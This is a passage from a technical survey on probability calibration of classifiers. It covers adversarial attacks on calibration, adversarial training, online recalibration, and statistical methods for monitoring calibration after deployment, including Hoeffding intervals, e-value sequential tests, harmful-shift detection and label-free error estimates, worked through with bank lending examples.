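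On the eight data sets without a known shift, the error under attack stayed below the limit in 90% to 99% of bins. The limits were loose, and for the two smaller transformers they differed from the actual error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average. Using the error observed on attacked images as the limit worked in only 34% to 48% of bins, which is not surprising, since an estimate without a safety margin should be too low about half the time. On the three data sets whose training and test images differ, the new limits held less often, in only 23% to 57% of bins with a ResNet-18.

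These limits are not strictly proven. Fillioux and colleagues measure the slope at the original image, but a score that is flat there can drop steeply nearby. The Hoeffding margin accounts for random variation in the sample but not for correct predictions that the attack makes wrong. The researchers describe their work as an exploratory first step.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces a compute-intensive certificate of a prediction's robustness with an approximation that needs little compute, tuned so that it wrongly approves at most a chosen share of cases. This limit applies to the average over all inputs, so the approximation may wrongly approve a much larger share of cases in one class or group.

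### Training against attacks

Adversarial training trains a model on inputs altered to make it fail. This makes the model more resistant to attack but often worsens its calibration or accuracy on clean data. Emde and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 had a calibration error of 20.7% without any attack, higher than the 18.8% of an ordinary network under their most damaging attack. The results were better on ImageNet, where adversarial training raised calibration error on clean data from 3.7% to 9.0% but lowered it under attack from 47.2% to 13.5%.

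Obadinma and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy from 88% to 79% and still left a calibration error of 0.431 under attack. Three of the most robust published models had lower calibration errors under attack, from 0.21 to 0.25, but their errors were still 0.14 to 0.19 without an attack, and their accuracy was only 62% to 69%.

To defend against attacks that target calibration, Emde and colleagues fine-tuned smoothed models on inputs altered to maximise either the Brier score or the calibration error. For changes of length 1 on CIFAR-10, the approximate worst calibration error fell from 0.564 to 0.471. The same amount of extra ordinary adversarial training lowered it to 0.517, so about half of the gain came from longer training. For lengths of 0.05 and 0.2, the gain was under one percentage point, and on ImageNet it was one to two points. The method takes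 only about 3% longer than adversarial training.

A model can also be robust to the attacks it was trained on but fail under others. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) found this for an adversarially trained model when the attack targeted entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. Ordinary attacks on CLIP, which matches images with text, lower both accuracy and entropy, so the model becomes more confident as it makes more mistakes. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that adversarial training with a penalty on misplaced certainty reduces this effect on 16 data sets.

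### Online recalibration and targeted cases

Online recalibration can adapt to an attack that affects most of the stream. The HOPS guarantee holds for every sequence of scores and labels, including manipulated scores, as long as the attacker does not know the current random draw. If every image undergoes the combined attack, low-confidence predictions are probably correct, and using the labels to recalibrate each bin can correct their confidence.

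The guarantee does not protect against an attack on a few chosen cases. Suppose a bin contains 9,900 honest borrowers, who default at a rate of 5%, and 100 fraudsters, who altered their applications to get into the bin and all default. The overall default rate is 595/10,000, so a forecast of 0.06 is almost perfectly calibrated for the bin as a whole. But it understates each fraudster's risk by 0.94, and honest borrowers are worse off because their forecast rises from 0.05 to 0.06.

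If the bank can recognise the suspicious applications, it can run a separate copy of the method for them. But the copy's guarantee is still weak after 100 cases. Even without separate bins for the model's scores, the bound for Foster's method is then 0.32, and the fraudsters may already have changed their pattern.

False labels also weaken online methods. If an attacker falsifies K of the T labels in a stream, the ℓ1 error against the true labels exceeds the error against the recorded labels by at most K/T. With 1% false labels, a bound of 0.05 becomes 0.06. However, the attacker can concentrate the false labels on one forecast, as in a calibration set.

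*Confidential Guardian* (2025) considers owners who deliberately lower a model's confidence in a chosen region of inputs so that the model abstains from deciding about certain people. The resulting miscalibration helps an auditor detect the manipulation, and detection is easier when the owner separates the region more clearly from other uncertain cases. But the auditor needs labelled cases from that region, because the model can be well calibrated elsewhere.

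## Checking calibration after deployment

A bank also needs labelled cases to check whether its own probabilities are still calibrated. Under its assumptions, histogram binning guarantees that each forecast lies within ε of the true frequency in its bin. The bank can use new outcomes to test whether this is still true, without knowing which assumption might have failed.

### Intervals for each bin

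Suppose a bin has a forecast of 0.20 and the original guarantee allowed an error of 0.051. The bank collects the outcomes of N new borrowers in the bin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the current default rate lies within √(ln(2/α)/(2N)) of the observed rate with probability at least 1 − α. For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, the bank needs 738 outcomes. For that margin to hold in ten bins at once with the same overall confidence, it needs about 1,200 outcomes in each.

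If 31% of the 738 borrowers defaulted, the interval runs from 0.26 to 0.36. This is entirely above the guarantee's upper limit of 0.251, so the guarantee has failed. If 28% defaulted, the interval starts at 0.23 and the guarantee may still hold. To confirm that it holds, the bank needs an interval that lies entirely between 0.149 and 0.251. With a margin of 0.05, this happens only if the observed rate is almost exactly 20%, so failing to detect a violation is weak evidence that the guarantee holds.

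### The cost of looking repeatedly

The 95% coverage of an ordinary confidence interval applies to a single check at a sample size chosen beforehand. A bank that recomputes such an interval (from the normal approximation) as labels arrive has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in ten equally spaced checks, and 37% in a hundred. If it never stops checking, a false alarm is certain. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated flips of a coin that shows 1 with probability 0.6. A 90% lower bound from the normal approximation was reliable at any single sample size, but its false alarm rate soon exceeded 10% when they checked it continuously.

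The union bound fixes this by dividing α among the looks. How α is divided matters if monitoring has no end date. If the bank looks after every 25 labels and halves the share of α each time, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality never falls below 0.118, because the shrinking share cancels the benefit of the extra data. If the share for look i is instead proportional to 1/i², the margin shrinks to zero.

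The bound that Gupta and colleagues give for early stopping also suits continuous checks, because it is time-uniform (valid at all sample sizes simultaneously). With probability at least 1 − α, the average label in each of B bins is always within

ε = [7·√(V·ln(1 + ln V)) + 5.3·ln(6.3B/α)] / N

of the true frequency. To compute V, take the squared difference between each label in the bin and the average of the labels before it, and add these up. If the sum is below 1, V is 1.

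The table gives the number of labels needed in one bin for a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence. The last row assumes a frequency near 50%.

| When the bank may look | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Once | 738 |
| At 12 sample sizes chosen beforehand | 1,235 |
| After every label, up to a planned maximum | 2,285 |
| After every label for ever, with shares proportional to 1/i² | 4,170 |
| After every label for ever, with the bound of Gupta and colleagues | 11,800 |

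Their bound has the better rate in theory, but its constants are so large that the simpler method gives a smaller margin here at any realistic sample size. For rare events, their margin is smaller because V is small. In a bin with 2% defaults and 738 labels, their margin is 0.076, compared with 0.109 for the simpler method.

### A sequential test, worked through

A test can raise an alarm sooner than an interval because it doesn't have to estimate the new frequency. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) builds such tests from e-values, which are non-negative numbers with an expected value of at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. One form, which *Bet on Features* (2026) uses to audit forecasts of quantiles, works like a bet against the forecaster. For a bin with forecast p:

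1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Before each outcome, choose a number λ using only past data. A positive λ bets that p is too low.
3. When the label y arrives, multiply the stake by 1 + λ(y − p).
4. Raise the alarm if the stake reaches 1/α.

If the true probability of label 1 given the past is p, the expected multiplier is 1, so the game is fair. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the stake ever reaching 1/α is at most α, however long the test runs.

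Suppose p is 0.20 and λ is 0.625. Each default multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each repaid loan multiplies it by 0.875. If 30 of the first 100 borrowers default, the stake is 1.5³⁰ × 0.875⁷⁰ = 16.7, just short of the threshold of 20 for α = 0.05. At a default rate of 30%, the alarm typically comes after about 106 loans. If 20 of the 100 default, the stake falls to 0.08.

This λ is the best choice for detecting a rate of 30%, but the stake tends to shrink if the true rate is 22%. The bank can split its initial stake over several values of λ, including negative ones, because a sum of fair bets is still fair. If it puts half the stake on λ = 0.625 and the rest on a bet that p is too high, the alarm takes about 131 loans to go off when the true rate is 30%.

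The test described so far rejects any departure from 0.20, including departures that the guarantee allows. To test the guarantee, the bank can bet against 0.251 instead. The expected multiplier is then at most 1 for every default rate up to 0.251. With the best λ, detecting a default rate of 30% now takes about 490 loans.

Correlated outcomes can cause false alarms. If the ten loans of a household default together, one defaulting household multiplies the stake by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and triggers the alarm even if 20% of households default, as predicted. The bank should make one bet per household, on the average of its ten outcomes.

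Late outcomes cause a related problem when successive forecasts cover overlapping periods, as when an institute issues yearly inflation forecasts every quarter. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that simply multiplying the e-values is then no longer valid at every moment. One remedy is to change the stopping rule, and another is to shrink each e-value by a correction factor, which greatly weakens the test. If the outcomes are independent, late outcomes only delay the alarm.

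A long calm period also makes the test slow. After 1,000 loans at the predicted rate, the stake is typically so close to zero that it would need over 900 loans at 30% to return to 1. The remedy is to start a new test at every loan and raise the alarm when any test reaches 1/δ. As Podkopaev and Ramdas note, a 1971 result by Lorden then guarantees an average of at least 1/δ observations before a false alarm. For one false alarm per 10,000 loans, the threshold is 10,000, and a jump to 30% takes about 327 loans to detect.

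### Alarms only for harmful shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should depend on how much a shift harms the model's performance, since many shifts need no response. Their test tracks a risk, such as the error rate, defined as the average of a chosen loss. It computes an upper bound on the source risk from held-out data and, after each new label, a time-uniform lower bound on the target risk. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. If each bound fails with probability at most δ/2, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. The target cases must be independent, but their distribution may drift, in which case the test tracks the average target risk so far.

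In one simulation, the tolerance was 5 percentage points, and 1,000 source cases gave an upper bound on the source error about 2.5 points above the measured rate. The alarm therefore went off only if the lower bound on the target error was at least 7.5 points above the measured source error. The test would probably miss a harmful increase of 6 points, however many target labels arrived. A larger source sample narrows the gap between the tolerance and the alarm threshold. In another simulation, the share of positive cases rose from 25% to 85% in steps of 10 points every 200 cases, and the test consistently detected the harm.

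The test also separated harmful from harmless changes to images. Of several distortions of handwritten digits, only moving the digit within the image consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance of 10 points, although this change looks mild to a person. By contrast, a test for any departure from i.i.d. data gave similar results for harmless and harmful drift. It also missed a harmful shift that was present from the first case, because data that all come from the same new distribution are still i.i.d.

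*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, smaller increases in risk take longer to detect on average. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests the same kind of average risk and also aims to detect increases quickly while controlling the rate of false alarms.

The Brier score is suitable for monitoring because, unlike log loss, it is bounded, but it can rise while the forecasts remain calibrated. If the default rate moves from 10% to 50% and a constant forecast moves with it, the Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.25. The score can also stay the same when calibration fails completely, since a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether half of the borrowers default or all of them do. A bank that wants to monitor calibration should therefore test calibration in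 each bin as well as the overall score.

### A certificate under two kinds of shift

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well repairs and monitoring work when the data shift after a system is certified. Their system acts only on predictions whose score exceeds a threshold. The certificate guarantees that at least 90% of these predictions are correct in every reporting unit (a group of predicted classes, for example), with a joint failure probability of 10%. Certifying precision in this way reveals little about calibration, since predictions with a score of 0.99 could be correct only 91% of the time and still meet the 90% requirement.

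The number of labels needed depends mostly on the gap between the true error rate and the limit. With 50 units, a joint failure probability of 5% and a true error rate of 5%, each unit needs 450 labelled predictions for an 80% chance of a certificate. If the true error rate is 9%, each unit needs 13,407.

The shift experiments used five models that sort requests to a virtual assistant by intent, with 30 repetitions each. To change the class frequencies, Priye and colleagues raised the share of requests that fit none of the known intents from about 6% in the original data to 30%. To create a conditional shift, they turned a fixed percentage of the correct high-confidence predictions into errors without changing the inputs. For conditional shift, the first column gives this percentage.

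| Shift | Repair | Precision | Share of requests served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class frequencies | None | 0.753 | – |
| Class frequencies | Exact weights | 0.935 | 45.5% |
| Class frequencies | Estimated weights | 0.867 | 68.7% |
| Conditional, 5% | Fresh labels | 0.913 | 51.7% |
| Conditional, 10% | Fresh labels | – | 0% |

Exact weights restored the promised 90% precision, but the system then served fewer than half of the requests. With estimated weights it served more, but precision was below 90%. Input weights cannot correct conditional shift. Under that shift, fresh labels worked at 5%, but at 10% no repetition produced a certificate. The precision figures exclude repetitions in which the system served nothing, but the shares of requests served include them.

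The monitor checked two signals at 40 points in time and obtained labels for 5% of the traffic. Within 2,000 probes, it detected 11.3% of the conditional shifts that turned 2.5% of correct high-confidence predictions into errors. This probably means that it raised an alarm in 11.3% of the runs. If each probe is a labelled request, 2,000 probes correspond to 40,000 requests, and the system would have served all of them without a warning in nearly nine runs out of ten.

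Such a shift is small. If 5% of the served predictions were wrong before it, about 7.4% would be wrong afterwards, still within the 10% limit, so a monitor can miss this shift without missing a broken certificate. But a small shift can use up most of the safety margin unnoticed, and no monitor protects the requests served before it raises an alarm.

### Estimates without target labels

When labels arrive late, a bank can estimate its calibration error under covariate shift from old labels and new inputs. In each bin, it computes the gap between the forecast and the importance-weighted average label. It then averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its share of target cases. In the hospital example, the weighted average label for the forecast of 0.32 is 0.68, so the estimated gap is 0.36. Errors in the importance weights cause errors in this estimate. If the hospital gives patients who live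 alone a weight of 2 instead of 4, the estimated gap is 0.28. Large weights also make the estimate noisy, as they do for reweighted forecasts.

*Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* estimates how often label 1 occurs in each bin after class frequencies change. The estimate is the share of all source cases that fall in the bin and have label 1, multiplied by the weight of class 1 and divided by the share of target cases in the bin. Suppose positives fall from 50% of source cases to 10% of target cases, which gives class 1 a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If a bin holds 10% of the source cases, of which 30% are positive, and 13.2% of the target cases, the estimated frequency is 0.2 × 0.03/0.132 = 0.045. An uncorrected forecast of 0.30 is then too high by 0.255. *LaSCal*, by the same group, uses an estimator of this kind to recalibrate a model without target labels.

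If label shift holds and the class weights are right, the estimate converges to the true calibration error as the sample grows. The table compares the estimate with the calibration error computed from target labels, on product reviews and wildlife photographs resampled to equal class frequencies. Calibration error here is based on squared gaps between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, averaged over the classes and multiplied by 100.

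| Data and model | Source error | Target error, with labels | Target error, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, RoBERTa | 0.92 | 2.27 | 2.02 |
| Reviews, BERT | 0.29 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| Photographs, ResNet-50 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| Photographs, ViT-Large | 0.75 | 1.08 | 1.38 |

The estimates correctly showed that calibration had worsened, but they were off by 11% to 28% on the size of the error. In tests on tumour images, the variance was higher when the shift was stronger, and the estimates were least accurate with only 1,000 source and 1,000 target cases. In a separate experiment, the weights were unreliable for classes with fewer than 20 source cases.

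The method for estimating the class weights also matters, because maximum likelihood requires calibrated scores and the calibration is in doubt. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* shows that when there are several classes, calibrating each class's probability separately is not enough for maximum likelihood. In a comparison of four methods, a regularised version of the confusion-matrix method gave the most accurate estimates of calibration error.

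When an estimator's assumption is false, its estimate of the calibration error can be low even though the true error is high. Consider the recession that doubles everyone's risk but leaves the applications unchanged. If the bank's calibration error was 0.01 before the recession and the average risk rises from 10% to 20%, the true error becomes about 0.10. Both estimators still return 0.01 because the applications show no change to correct for. Their agreement is not evidence that either estimate is right, since both rely on the same applications.

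The label-shift assumption does allow a partial check. It implies that the bin from the earlier example should hold 0.2 × 3% + 1.8 × 7% = 13.2% of the target data. If the bin holds 20% of a large target sample, the assumption or the weights must be wrong. However, every bin would pass this check during the recession.

### How bins distort the estimated error

Even with target labels, an estimate of the calibration error depends on the bins. Wide bins can make the estimate too low because errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose half of the cases in a bin have a forecast of 0.32 and a true frequency of 0.42, and the other half have a forecast of 0.38 and a true frequency of 0.28. The average forecast and the average frequency are both 0.35, so the binned error is 0, although every forecast is off by 0.10. Histogram binning avoids this cancellation if the bank checks each distinct forecast separately.

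Narrow bins inflate the estimated calibration error, because chance differences between forecasts and outcomes count as positive errors whatever their direction. If a perfectly calibrated model's forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its estimated ℓ1 calibration error on 1,000 labels is about 0.03 with 10 bins and 0.07 with 50. If a bank using 10 bins measured 0.01 on 10,000 labels before deployment and 0.03 on 1,000 labels afterwards, its model's calibration may not have changed.

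To estimate how much of a measured error is due to chance, the bank can draw artificial labels from its own forecasts, compute the binned error, and repeat this many times. A real error within the usual range of these values is not evidence of miscalibration. The artificial labels are independent, so this range is too narrow if real outcomes are correlated.

### After an alarm

The bank should first stop using the affected forecasts as they stand. It can send these cases to a loan officer or replace the single probability with an interval. The bank can detect that a forecast is wrong long before it can estimate the size of the error. After 106 loans with a 30% default rate, the simpler time-uniform interval still runs from 0.05 to 0.55. If the bank can justify a limit on how far the odds have changed, it can use a worst-case interval instead. For a forecast of 0.20 and odds that have changed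 by at most a factor of 2, this interval runs from 0.11 to 0.33.

The next step after an alarm is to collect new labels from a random sample of cases in every bin. The labels that triggered the alarm exaggerate the change, because the alarm goes off when defaults happen to be frequent. In the worked example, an alarm at the 50th loan requires at least 18 defaults, a rate of 36%, whatever the true rate is. A bank that uses this rate as its new forecast will probably forecast too many defaults.

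With fresh labels, the bank can look for the cause. It should first rule out faults in the data. If a new application form asks for monthly income and the model expects annual income, the bank should correct the form, not the probabilities. If the data are sound, it can compare the fresh averages with those that each correction predicts from the old data. If reweighting for the new mix of applicants gives 0.21, but the interval from the fresh labels runs from 0.25 to 0.35, the mix alone does not explain the change.

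The cause determines which data the bank can use for recalibration. Old labels remain useful if a correction for covariate shift or label shift fits the fresh labels. After a conditional shift, the bank should rely on the fresh labels and use fewer bins if those labels are scarce. If the frequencies are still changing, a single recalibration will soon be out of date, so a moving window or an online method is more suitable.

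Finally, the bank has to test the new forecasts on labels that it did not use to fit them, because histogram binning has zero error on its own calibration set by construction. The bank can restart the sequential test with a stake of 1 and use each later label to test the current forecast before using it to update that forecast. If the bank expects several rounds of repair, it can set α to 0.025 for the first test and halve it for each later one, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5%. The wide interval should stay in use until the new labels place the true frequency within the promised distance of the new forecast.
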